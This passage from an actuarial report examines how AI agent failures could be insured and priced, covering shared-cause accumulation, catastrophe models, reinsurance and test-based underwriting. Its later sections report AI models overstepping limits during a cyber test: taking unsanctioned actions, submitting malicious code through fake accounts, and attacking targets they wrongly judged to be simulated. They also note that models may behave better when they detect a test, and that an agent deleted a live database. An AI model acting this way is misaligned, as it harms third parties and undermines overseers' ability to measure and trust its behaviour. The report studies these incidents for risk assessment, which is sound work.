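Both portfolios have the same expected loss, but the one with the common shock needs far more capital. With 10,000 policies, the 99.9% quantile of the annual total is about $315 million if losses are independent and $20 billion with the common shock. The paper also proves that if an insurer's assets per policy stay clearly below the average shock loss, its annual chance of ruin tends to at least q as it adds policies. In the example, an insurer with $1.9 million of assets per policy would fail in any year with a shock. If capital costs 5% a year, holding $2 million per policy costs $100,000 annually, four times the expected loss.

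Ten years of claims would probably not reveal the problem. The decade has a 90% chance of containing no shock, and claims would then average about $5,000 per policy. An insurer charging $15,000 would look very profitable while collecting less than its expected loss. If q were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be only about $7,000, and the same premium would more than cover it. A decade without a shock is likely under either value.

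Policy limits don't solve this problem on their own, because they cap what an insurer pays each firm but not how many firms claim together. An analyst could treat the shock as a single $20 billion loss instead of 10,000 separate ones, just as the attack on Hugging Face makes more sense as one event than as 700. The tail then depends on how many customers share the cause and how much each one loses.

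The assumption that a shock hits every policy is extreme. If it reached only 40% of policies, the standard deviation of the average would tend to about $79,400. Spreading customers across different models can therefore reduce accumulation risk, but only if the models don't fail together.

### Where shared causes come from

According to AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking that agents run on. The largest of the three model providers must therefore have at least 27% of deployments, so a fault affecting all its models could reach that share of the market.

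The report describes several ways in which losses could spread.

| Shared cause | How losses spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | Applications built on the model change behaviour together | A 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering |
| Provider outage | Agents stop at every firm that depends on the provider | A region-wide failure at a cloud company |
| Shared tool or protocol | One flaw reaches everyone who uses the tool | A vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce that could expose customer data |
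| Common vulnerability | One attack works against agents from many developers | Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, so far only in demonstrations |
| Interacting agents | One agent's behaviour changes what others do | Trading algorithms that amplify each other's sales in a flash crash |
| Legal change | One ruling increases many firms' liability | Shifts in legal doctrine that contributed to a liability insurance crisis in the 1980s |

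These causes would produce different patterns of loss. During an outage, firms know at once that their agents have stopped, and the cost depends largely on how long the outage lasts. After a faulty update, agents keep working, so losses can build up until someone notices. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after a week. If an update made coding agents 50 times as likely to delete the wrong data, and all 1,000 firms in the running example used it for a week, together they would expect about 96 losses, nearly as many as in a normal year.

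A legal ruling can make existing accidents more expensive, though it doesn't cause new ones. Model retirement could also cause accidents, because when a provider withdraws a popular model, many firms have to change systems at about the same time.

The least understood accidents are those that arise when agents interact. AIUC's report estimates that no more than 50 people worldwide study these collective failures full time. It gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat. In 2023, users prompted the chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. The effect was unplanned and mostly harmless, but a similar loop among agents that buy and sell could be expensive.

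AIUC's report also gives reasons a fault might spread less widely than the concentration figures suggest. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. Most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw may disappear before it causes a large loss. The report adds that security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale.

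Backups protect better against outages than against bad decisions. A system can switch providers automatically when a model stops responding, but a wrong payment may not trigger a switch because the model still appears to work. Backups and frequent model replacement probably make a long, market-wide outage unlikely, but each new release could introduce another shared fault.

### The case that AI is not a single point of failure

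Some specialists in cyber catastrophes think the danger of one huge AI event is overstated. A single point of failure is a shared technology whose breakdown could disrupt many companies. In 2025, analysts from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter told a meeting of actuaries that AI alone does not create the kind that usually concerns catastrophe modellers, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*.

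Rich McCauley, one of the analysts, argued that companies had not adopted AI widely enough, or come to depend on it for enough of their revenue, to qualify. He said two leading developers of cyber catastrophe models, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed. In their view, AI would initially make existing attacks more frequent and more severe.

A model's share of deployments, even if it is 80%, does not measure how much income depends on them. A firm whose agent helps programmers write code can probably tolerate a day without it, but a firm whose agent takes all its bookings may lose a day's revenue.

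The analysts did not rule out accumulation entirely. Matthew Berninger, from the broker's parent group, acknowledged some risk that a ChatGPT outage would affect many firms, and noted that a company that downloads a flawed model brings the flaw into its own systems. He added that if AI let an attacker carry out 100 attacks a week instead of 10, the result could start to look like an accumulation.

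Berninger's example somewhat weakens the reassurance. If attacks become more frequent everywhere, every policyholder's λ rises, and an insurer can't diversify that away either. In a portfolio that normally has 200 claims of $250,000 each, doubling the claim rate adds $50 million to the expected cost, even though no single event affects more than one firm.

The evidence has also changed since 2025. AIUC reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% that year. In September 2026, CyberCube published a framework for AI losses that treats AI as a possible single point of failure. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum write in *Machine State of Mind* that thousands of organisations now depend on a handful of models and their supporting software, and that accumulation risk will increase as firms rely on them more. Guy Carpenter's analysts may have been right about AI in 2025,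 but their conclusion depended on a level of use that firms have since exceeded.

### A maximum loss without a probability

An insurer that can't estimate q can still calculate the most it would have to pay. In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re gave the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit. The average premium is $15,000, so the insurer collects $150 million a year. About 200 customers a year have an ordinary incident, costing $250,000 on average. Expected losses are therefore $50 million a year, which leaves plenty of room for expenses and profit.

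Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with its underlying model so that the assistant recommends code containing a backdoor. Gen Re argues that nobody can estimate the probability of such an event, and calculates its maximum cost to the insurer instead.

| Terms and information | Firms affected | Maximum payment per firm | Maximum total | Share of annual premium |
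|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy limit | 4,000 | $2 million | $8 billion | 5,333% |
| $100,000 sub-limit | 4,000 | $100,000 | $400 million | 267% |
| $100,000 sub-limit, but no record of who uses which supplier | 10,000 | $100,000 | $1 billion | 667% |

A sub-limit is a lower cap on one kind of loss, in this case losses from a shared software supplier. Similarly, the industry's template wording for cyber policies sets a separate limit for all losses from a widespread event, which it defines as one that affects at least a stated number of outside computer systems, such as five.

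Gen Re chose its sub-limit with reinsurance in mind. In the most common kind of cyber reinsurance, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and losses, but often pays no more than about 300% of the premium it receives. If the insurer passes on half of its business under such a contract, the reinsurer receives $75 million and pays at most $225 million. With the sub-limit, the shared event and a normal year's claims cost a total of $450 million, so the reinsurer and the insurer each pay $225 million. Without the sub-limit, the total could be $8.05 billion, and the insurer would have to pay more than $7.8 billion of it.

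The sub-limit also reduces the scatter in the common-shock calculation. If the shock has a 1% annual chance and reaches 40% of policies, the minimum standard deviation of the average loss falls from about $79,400 to $3,800. The limit reduces the cost of the shock whatever its probability, so the insurer benefits without knowing q.

But the insurer can't set a premium from the maximum alone. The $400 million event adds $40 to the annual cost of each policy if it happens once in 1,000 years, and $2,000 if it happens once in 20 years. The insurer may have enough capital to cover the event in either case, but still charge premiums too low to cover the long-run cost.

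The maximum can also be far higher than the actual loss. Gomes notes that the sum of the caps on customers' use of a software service is a valid but loose upper bound. Similarly, a backdoor in 4,000 firms' code need not cause a large loss at every one. If one firm in 20 lost the full $2 million and the rest lost nothing, the insurer would pay $400 million without any sub-limit, rather than the maximum of $8 billion.

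In other respects the maximum is too low. It covers one event, so two shared failures in a year could cost twice as much. The $400 million figure also depends on the insurer knowing which customers use which suppliers. If 7,000 customers depended on a software library without the insurer knowing, a flaw in it could cost $700 million. The same accident might also trigger other policies the insurer has sold, such as professional liability cover.

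Applying cyber policy wording to agents could also create disputes. A faulty model might send thousands of wrong payments while every computer involved works normally. An insurer and its customer could then disagree about whether the fault had affected the required number of computer systems. It would make more sense for agent policies to define the event by the shared model or supplier that caused the losses.

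A sub-limit protects the insurer mainly by moving losses to its customers. If all 4,000 firms lost $2 million each, they would bear $7.6 billion themselves.

### What cyber catastrophe models can add

Cyber catastrophe models try to estimate the probability of events like Gen Re's. Laux and colleagues describe the four components of a cyber event in CyberCube's catalogue: an attacker, the attacker's methods, a shared technology and the resulting damage. Modellers combine these into a set of possible events and give each one an annual rate. They then calculate insurance payouts much as hurricane modellers do, except that a firm's exposure depends on which technology it uses, not on where its buildings are.

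If event j has annual rate ν_j and would cost the insurer L_j, the expected annual loss is the sum of ν_j × L_j over all events. The annual rate of losses above a given amount is the sum of ν_j over the events that would cost more than that. The table shows a small event set for Gen Re's portfolio, with invented rates and losses.

| Event | Annual rate | Firms affected | Payment per firm | Total |
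|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day cloud outage | 1 in 20 | 3,000 | $20,000 | $60 million |
| Faulty update to the coding assistant | 1 in 50 | 4,000 | $50,000 | $200 million |
| Backdoor in the coding assistant's code | 1 in 200 | 4,000 | $100,000 | $400 million |

The expected annual loss from these events is $9 million. A loss above $100 million happens once in 40 years on average, and one above $300 million once in 200 years. An insurer can use these results to set premiums and buy reinsurance, which it couldn't do with the maximum loss alone. But the results depend heavily on the rates. If the backdoor has a rate of 1 in 20, the expected annual loss triples to $27 million.

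Estimated rates for events that have never happened depend largely on judgement. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* describes a survey in which CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re asked 93 cybersecurity experts about systemic risks. The companies wanted to improve their scenarios and check whether their models' assumptions about protective measures still held. Such surveys can correct obvious mistakes, but they have the same weaknesses as the scenario workshops that banks used.

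The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gave modellers a real event to compare with their scenarios. A faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world. An event set containing only malicious attacks would have missed it, because there was no attacker. McCauley noted that cyber policies still covered business interruption from the outage, and that insurers sometimes don't appreciate an exposure until after an event. A faulty model update would be similar, because it would also come from a trusted supplier and involve no attacker.

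The outage also showed how hard it is to measure a shared loss even after it has happened. Trout cites estimates of insurers' costs that range from $400 million to nearly four times that. Delta Air Lines alone claimed about $500 million, a disputed figure that *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses as a guide to the possible size of software losses. If Delta's claim is roughly right, one company's total loss was comparable to the lowest estimate for all insurers.

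The CrowdStrike outage may also understate how severe a shared agent failure could be. Companies can often recover from cyber events by restarting their computers and restoring their data. Actuarial Review cites the argument that cyber losses therefore have a lower maximum than losses from other systemic risks. Firms can't always reverse what an agent does, especially if it deletes the only copy of a file or sends money to someone who won't return it. A faulty update to a widely used agent could cause many irreversible losses before the provider withdrew it.

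### Is there a catastrophe model for AI?

As of late 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced a catastrophe model for AI agent failures. In its threat briefing for the first half of the year, CyberCube called on modellers to start including AI, and said they would need to explicitly model shared dependence on computing, cloud and model providers if AI became core infrastructure. AIUC made a similar request in its July report, asking for scenarios with defined events, probable maximum losses, and 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year estimates, as well as an account of how losses would spread.

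CyberCube's September framework is a step towards such a model. It sorts AI losses into six families, including bad automated decisions, physical accidents and failures of shared suppliers. Jon Laux, the company's vice-president of product, said at the launch that he hoped it would be "the beginning of the journey" (CyberCube, 2026). Insurers can use the families to decide what to model, but they still need a rate and a cost for each event.

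The biggest practical problem is finding out how firms use AI. According to Laux and colleagues, an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. An insurer might therefore know that 4,000 customers depend on one model without knowing whether their agents summarise meetings or move money. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date. Laux and colleagues expect that insurers will eventually need to observe customers' systems more often, with their consent.

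AIUC's report lists other figures that nobody systematically tracks, such as the share of agents that depend on the same tools and data sources and volume of traffic between agents. With those figures, a modeller could estimate how far a fault would spread. The cost at each firm would still depend on what its agents had permission to do.

### Why insurers may not share the risk

Insurers usually spread catastrophe losses among many companies through reinsurance. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, show that this can fail even when the industry has enough capital to bear the losses. The problem arises when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, so their owners can't lose more than they invested. Eling and Schnell (2020) applied the idea to extreme cyber losses.

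In a simple example of the trap, several insurers each have $30 million of capital and an independent 2% chance each year of a $100 million loss from a shared failure among their customers. Some of them agree to split any such losses equally.

| Insurers sharing losses | Cost to each of one event | Annual chance that each fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 2.0% |
| 2 | $50 million | 4.0% |
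| 3 | $33.3 million | 5.9% |
| 4 | $25 million | 0.2% |
| 8 | $12.5 million | 0.04% |

If only two or three insurers share their risks, any one event ruins them all, so each is more likely to fail than it would be alone. With four members, they can survive one event together, and the chance of failure drops sharply. No insurer has a reason to join just one or two others, so the group may never grow large enough to work. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency may be able to solve this by coordinating the insurers. The joint body that American insurers created for nuclear reactors is one example.

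For AI agents, there may not be enough independent risks to share. Suppose each insurer covers the customers of a different model provider. With only three main providers, the arrangement would have three members, and each insurer's chance of failure would be 5.9% instead of 2%. This result depends on capital. If each insurer had $35 million instead of $30 million, three members would be enough, and the chance of failure would fall to about 0.1%.

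If all the insurers' customers depend on the same provider, sharing losses doesn't help, because a fault at that provider would cost every insurer $100 million at the same time and none could pay for another's losses. Even an insurer that is well diversified across countries and industries can have this problem, since a hospital in Canada and a retailer in Spain may use the same model.

Capital from outside the insurance industry could help. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds for hurricanes, and investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that there is no agreed equivalent trigger for AI. A hurricane has a measurable wind speed, but a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model may have little to do with insurers' losses. For example, a faulty agent that never goes offline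 could cost billions without triggering a bond based on hours of downtime.

Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covered losses accumulating across insurers. They expect simpler measures to come first, such as special limits for failures at model providers and groups of similar firms that insure one another. Customers can also reduce the risk by arranging a second provider, if it has enough capacity when everyone else switches too. A government guarantee could cover the most losses, but Leung and colleagues consider it unlikely until a large AI failure forces the government to act. They say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

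## Can testing agents stand in for a claims history?

Tests can show that one agent, task or safeguard is riskier than another, but they don't yet give a frequency or a cost that an insurer could use directly to set a premium. Their advantage is that insurers don't have to wait for accidents. AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers use agents' performance test scores as "quasi-actuarial data". The precedent is the penetration test in cyber insurance, in which hired specialists try to break into a customer's systems.

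The basic calculation is simple. A tester runs the agent many times on tasks like the customer's and finds that a share p of runs end in a costly failure. If the customer makes n runs a year and the average failure costs E[X], the expected annual loss is

n × p × E[X].

Measuring p by testing is hard because p is usually tiny. At the running example's rate of 10 losses per million runs, a tester who made 10,000 runs would have a 90% chance of seeing no losses. Measuring p to within about 20% would take about 10 million runs, as many as the customers make in a year. Researchers have therefore looked for something more common than losses to measure, such as risky actions or small probabilities of failure.

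### Scoring what an agent does

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes a method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of an agent's tool calls and messages during one task. The method combines it with facts about the customer to estimate an expected claim:

1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
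2. It scores how irreversible the action is. Reading a file scores 0, editing a version-controlled file 0.1, a committed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1.
3. It also scores the action's reach, its uncertainty, its timing and how clearly the logs would show that the agent had caused a loss. It multiplies a weighted sum of these by the irreversibility score, so a fully reversible action adds no risk.
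4. It combines the action scores into a score R for the whole trace, with 60% of the weight on the average action and 40% on the worst fifth.
5. It converts R into a claim probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).
6. It estimates severity from the type of task and the customer's assets, and applies the terms of the policy.

With a deductible D, a limit C and a share ρ of the loss that the customer keeps, the expected claim is

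p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(X − D, 0), C)].

The factor v, between 0 and 1, reduces the claim when the logs make it hard to prove that the agent was responsible.

In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then runs a migration, a bulk change to stored records, on a live database. Eight of its ten actions score 0 and the code edit scores 0.08. The migration scores

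0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62.

The trace score is 0.29 and the claim probability is 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Under invented policy terms of a $2,000 deductible, ρ of 20% and v of 0.9, the expected claim would be about $4,330. The suggested premium is $12,324, which includes a charge for extreme losses but does not account for those terms. Few customers would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one task, so the alert the method would raise at the migration is probably more useful than the premium.

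These figures depend on small details of the calculation. The worked example puts the 40% weight on the single worst action, but the formula specifies the average of the worst fifth, which would include the code edit and lower the claim probability to 13%. The constants 3 and 6 are defaults, and they give a claim probability of 4.7% to an agent that has only read files. The researchers expect insurers to recalibrate the constants with real failures from each field.

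### What the results rest on

The largest reported improvement comes from a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks. Trace-economic pricing had an average error of $569 a task, compared with $17,700 when every customer was charged the same premium. But the simulator first drew each task's true failure probability and then generated the agent's actions from it, with some noise, so the method mostly had to recover that probability from the traces. The flat premium was also easy to improve on, since the average failure cost $4,100 in document work and $501,000 in financial work.

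The signal is much weaker in real logs. The researchers compared failed and successful tasks in 5,000 logs from coding agents. In a random pair of one failed and one successful task, the failed task had the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 68%. A failed task here was an unsolved coding problem, which doesn't necessarily cost anyone money.

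An expert also reviewed the labels on 300 real traces and accepted 295 unchanged. The expert started from suggested labels, which makes agreement more likely. The expert rated the reasoning about losses as fully sound in only 54% of cases and partly sound in the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the review did not validate the dollar amounts.

Another test used 1,000 real coding traces to compare rules for when a human should step in. One rule called for intervention only when the expected saving exceeded the cost. It affected 19% of tasks and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks (CVaR95) by 72%, to about $3,100. A cruder rule that stopped every deletion, database change and payment affected 26% of tasks and left that average at about $5,000. The traces contain no actual losses, so the researchers calculated them with their own rules and assumed how much an intervention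 would prevent. The advantage over the cruder rule is therefore more informative than the 72%.

All the severities are assumptions too. The researchers chose a lognormal distribution for each type of task and compared its scale with losses from 31 public events. The losses range from an $812 award over wrong advice by Air Canada's chatbot to a projected $2.3 billion from the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, an American payments processor. Most of the events were data breaches, cyberattacks or software failures that involved no AI agent. Only two concerned finance, the most expensive category.

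One of those two is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost about $460 million in 2012 through faulty trading software. Under the assumed finance distribution, each failure has about a one in 17 million chance of causing a loss of that size. A Pareto distribution with the same average and α = 1.5 would make such a loss about 120 times as likely. The public events show that enormous losses are possible, but they had little influence on the model's estimate of how often such losses occur.

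The paper also proves that traces improve prices once an insurer has enough comparable tasks. The proof requires a maximum loss, independent tasks and a defined role, meaning a fixed type of work with limited permissions. Other things being equal, the number of tasks needed grows with the fourth power of the maximum loss, so raising the maximum from $1 million to $10 million multiplies that number by 10,000. A policy limit can provide the maximum. Independence fails when one fault hits many customers, a case the paper handles separately with its common-shock formula.

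Whether an agent has a defined role may be the hardest condition to check. The PocketOS agent had a seemingly narrow role, a routine job in a test environment, but it could delete the live database. An insurer would have to verify which systems an agent can access as well as what its owner asked it to do.

Insurers still need capital even when their prices are accurate. In the researchers' simulations, premiums that included the standard charge for extreme losses covered one period's claims and expenses in only 24% of portfolios. More than tripling that charge raised the figure to 80%, but fewer customers would then buy cover.

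### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model that answers a question safely once might answer it harmfully on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to forecast failures that a small test would miss. They measure the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, then study how the highest p grows with the number of queries.

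They first convert p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, which also underlies the generalised Pareto fits that banks used, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail of the scores follows

ln P(score > s) ≈ as + b, with a below zero.

Setting the probability equal to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. The formula implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the rest are forecasts.

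| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures. But among a million users' queries, at least one query would probably fail about once in every 15 attempts.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average miss was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were very far off. The method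 underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal alternative.

An insurer would care more about the chance that at least one of many queries goes wrong. Forecasts of that chance based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error of that size in the frequency would turn the running example's $3,000 premium into $150 or $60,000. The method is much better suited to warning a developer that a failure is likely than to setting a price.

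Jones and colleagues also used the method on behaviour closer to an agent's. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal. They caution that such answers might not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

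Testing agents that use tools this way would also take far more computing time. When the output of interest is one fixed sentence, the tester can calculate p from the model's output probabilities without repeated trials. For an agent, the tester has to repeat the whole task, which may take hours, and measuring a p of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of repeats. The forecasts also assume that customers' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and none extrapolates by more than a factor of 1,000.

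### How much a rate depends on the test

In July 2026, 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge included unsanctioned actions, a failure rate of 8.2%. UK AISI's *Incident Report* breaks the runs down by model. The intervals below are probably too narrow because they treat the runs as fully independent, which they were not.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
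|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate mainly reflects how often the institute ran Mythos 5. Without that model, the rate would have been 1 in 79, or 1.3%. An insurer would have to reweight the results by the models its customers use, and most of those customers can't buy Mythos 5 in the form the institute tested.

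The test conditions probably mattered as much as the models. The agents' job was to break into a simulated network, and they had open internet access, no cyber safeguards and no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. Open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The same models might therefore produce a much lower rate if the institute ran the challenge again.

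A firm whose agent sends invoices shares few of these conditions with the test. UK AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 4–15% interval covers only random variation between repeated runs of the same challenge, so a field rate could easily lie far outside it.

The runs also provide almost no information about severity. The institute found no real-world harm from them, partly because a software maintainer refused the malicious code an agent had submitted. An insurer would record ten near misses and no losses. To estimate expected losses from those near misses, it would need to know how likely such an attempt is to succeed and how much it would cost if it did.

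The starting point of a test also affects the rate. Anthropic later replayed the most serious case from a particular moment in the log. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Replays could still help an insurer measure rare failures. Suppose one run in 100,000 in customers' logs reaches a point where the agent is stuck and has access to something it could damage. If 10% of replays from such points end in a costly mistake, the overall rate is one in a million runs. A few hundred replays would give a rough estimate of the 10%, while estimating the overall rate from complete runs would take millions of them. The insurer would need access to the logs, and the replays would have to reproduce the customers' systems closely.

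### Do agents behave the same way outside a test?

An agent may behave differently if it concludes that its surroundings aren't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute recreated the July challenge in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so an insurer can't assume that such an agent would be more careful with people it knew to be real. Other developers' models gave similar results.

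The breaches in Anthropic's tests raise the same problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An ordinary customer would rarely tell an agent that, so these tests may overstate the risk.

Recognising a test can also make an agent look safer than it is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Improved training should eventually reduce insurance claims, whereas test awareness could improve scores while claims stay the same. For example, an agent that recognised 80% of tests and always behaved well in those would have a true failure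 rate five times the measured one.

Ordinary inconsistency is a less dramatic problem but probably affects more customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that agents' reliability, meaning their consistency, robustness and predictability, is improving more slowly than their capabilities. An average test score can hide this. Suppose two agents each complete 99% of a varied set of tasks, but one fails at random and the other always fails at the same 1% of tasks. A firm that gives an agent the same task 1,000 times a year should expect about 10 failures from the first agent and either none or 1,000 from the second. To tell them apart, a tester has to repeat the same tasks many times as well as try many different ones.

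### Calibrating tests with early claims

Insurers could use their first claims to correct the predictions they make from test results. Suppose an insurer predicts 50 losses across a portfolio in one year, and 20 occur. It could multiply its later predictions by 0.4. With only 20 claims, the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 0.24 to 0.62. But the same factor applies to the whole portfolio, so the insurer could use the corrected predictions to charge riskier customers more before any of them had a claims record.

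Test results can stand in for a claims history only if customers who do badly in tests also have more accidents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* presents its results as evidence about which pricing and control policies work better, not as final insurance rates. A few dozen claims could confirm whether the test ranking holds.

The same claims would also help correct the assumed cost of ordinary accidents, but not of extreme ones. Further testing wouldn't show what extreme accidents cost either, because an agent that deletes a copy of a database in a test environment doesn't cause any loss of business.

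## Can a risk be priced when it changes faster than claims arrive?

An insurer can price a fast-changing risk if its policies are small and short enough that it can survive mispricing them for a year or two. Cyber insurers survived this kind of error in 2020, when ransomware made their prices wrong. AI agents are harder to price because their use is growing so quickly that old claims are poor evidence about the systems firms run today.

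AIUC's usage index grew by a factor of about 4.4 a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the past year accounts for 1 − 1/4.4, or 77%, of all use to date, and use from more than three years ago accounts for about 1%.

A firm usually knows within months what it cost to restore a database, but its customers' lawsuits can take years to resolve. If liability claims take three years to settle, every settled claim comes from that oldest 1%. An insurer setting prices in late 2026 would rely on accidents from 2023 or earlier, when most products in use were chatbots.

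### Exposure, failure rate and cost

A process is non-stationary if its parameters change over time. In the expected annual loss, E × r × E[X], the amount of use (E), the rate of failure per use (r) and the average cost of a failure (E[X]) can all drift.

In AIUC's figures, use grew by a factor of 4.4 each year, while incidents per unit of use fell to about 44% of the previous year's level. If the average loss also rose by 20% a year, an invented figure, the expected annual loss would grow by a factor of about 2.33 a year. The running example's $3 million would become $7 million after one year and $16.3 million after two. An insurer that allowed only for growing use would forecast $13.2 million after one year, and one that allowed only for the falling incident rate would forecast $1.3 million.

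The three parts can also affect one another. According to AIUC's report, the length of task that agents can finish without help doubles roughly every four months, so a single run next year may involve much more work than one today. That run could be more likely to fail even if the agent makes fewer mistakes per step, and a failure could do more damage.

When losses become more expensive, the cost of covering large ones rises faster than the average loss. If every loss becomes 20% more expensive, the average rises by 20%. But in the Pareto pattern with α = 1.5, the number of losses above $1 million rises by 31% (a factor of 1.2^1.5), and so does the expected cost of cover above that amount.

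### What actuaries can do

Actuaries usually start by trending old losses forward. They multiply a loss from t years ago by (1 + i)^t, where i is the annual growth in costs, and adjust old frequencies in the same way. This works well for car repairs, whose prices rise fairly steadily. For AI agents, the insurer would have to estimate these growth rates from very few claims. Suppose it had 20 claims in one year and 30 in the next, from the same amount of use. Claim frequency appears to have grown by 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15% fall to a 164% rise. Over three years, those rates would compound to anything from a 38% fall to an 18-fold rise.

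Another remedy is to drop old data or give it less weight, which leaves a smaller sample. In the table below, the true expected number of claims next year is 20, and claims have been growing by 10% a year. The insurer forecasts by averaging the last few years' claim counts, which follow a Poisson distribution. The combined error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Years averaged | Shortfall from old data | Random error | Combined error | Combined error if claims grow 50% a year |
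|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Two years of data give the best forecast when growth is 10%, but at 50% growth, including the second year makes the forecast worse. Slow settlement adds further error. If claims from the last two years are still open, the newest complete year had an expected 5.9 claims. Multiplying that year's count by 1.5³ to account for growth brings the average back to 20 but also multiplies the random error, so the forecast would have a standard deviation of about 8.

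An actuary can use a model in which the claim rate changes over time, instead of choosing a cut-off. In a simple version, the logarithm of the rate changes each year by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The weight given to recent data then depends on σ and the number of claims. With about 20 claims a year, the latest year gets roughly 58% of the weight if the rate typically moves by 20% a year, and 20% if it moves by 5%. With only two claims a year, the latest year gets about a quarter of the weight even if the rate moves by 20%, because such a small count could easily be due to chance. The insurer must also estimate σ, which requires a long claims history.

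Leading indicators are signs of trouble that appear before claims do. An insurer could track how often customers reverse their agents' actions, which permissions agents have, when model providers release updates, and how agents score in tests. But the relationship between an indicator and losses can also change over time. For example, Railway extended the period in which customers can undo deletions. An insurer that counted mistaken deletions but used their average cost from before that change would probably overestimate its losses, because customers can now reverse more of them.

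### What happened with ransomware

Cyber insurers' losses changed suddenly around 2020. The *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, gives the figures up to 2021. *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023) reports the broker Aon's figures for 2022. The loss ratio is the share of premiums spent on claims and the cost of defending them.

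| Year | US cyber premiums | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.9 billion | 32% |
| 2018 | $2.0 billion | 35% |
| 2019 | $2.3 billion | 45% |
| 2020 | $2.8 billion | 67% |
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | 66% |
| 2022 | $7.2 billion | 45% |

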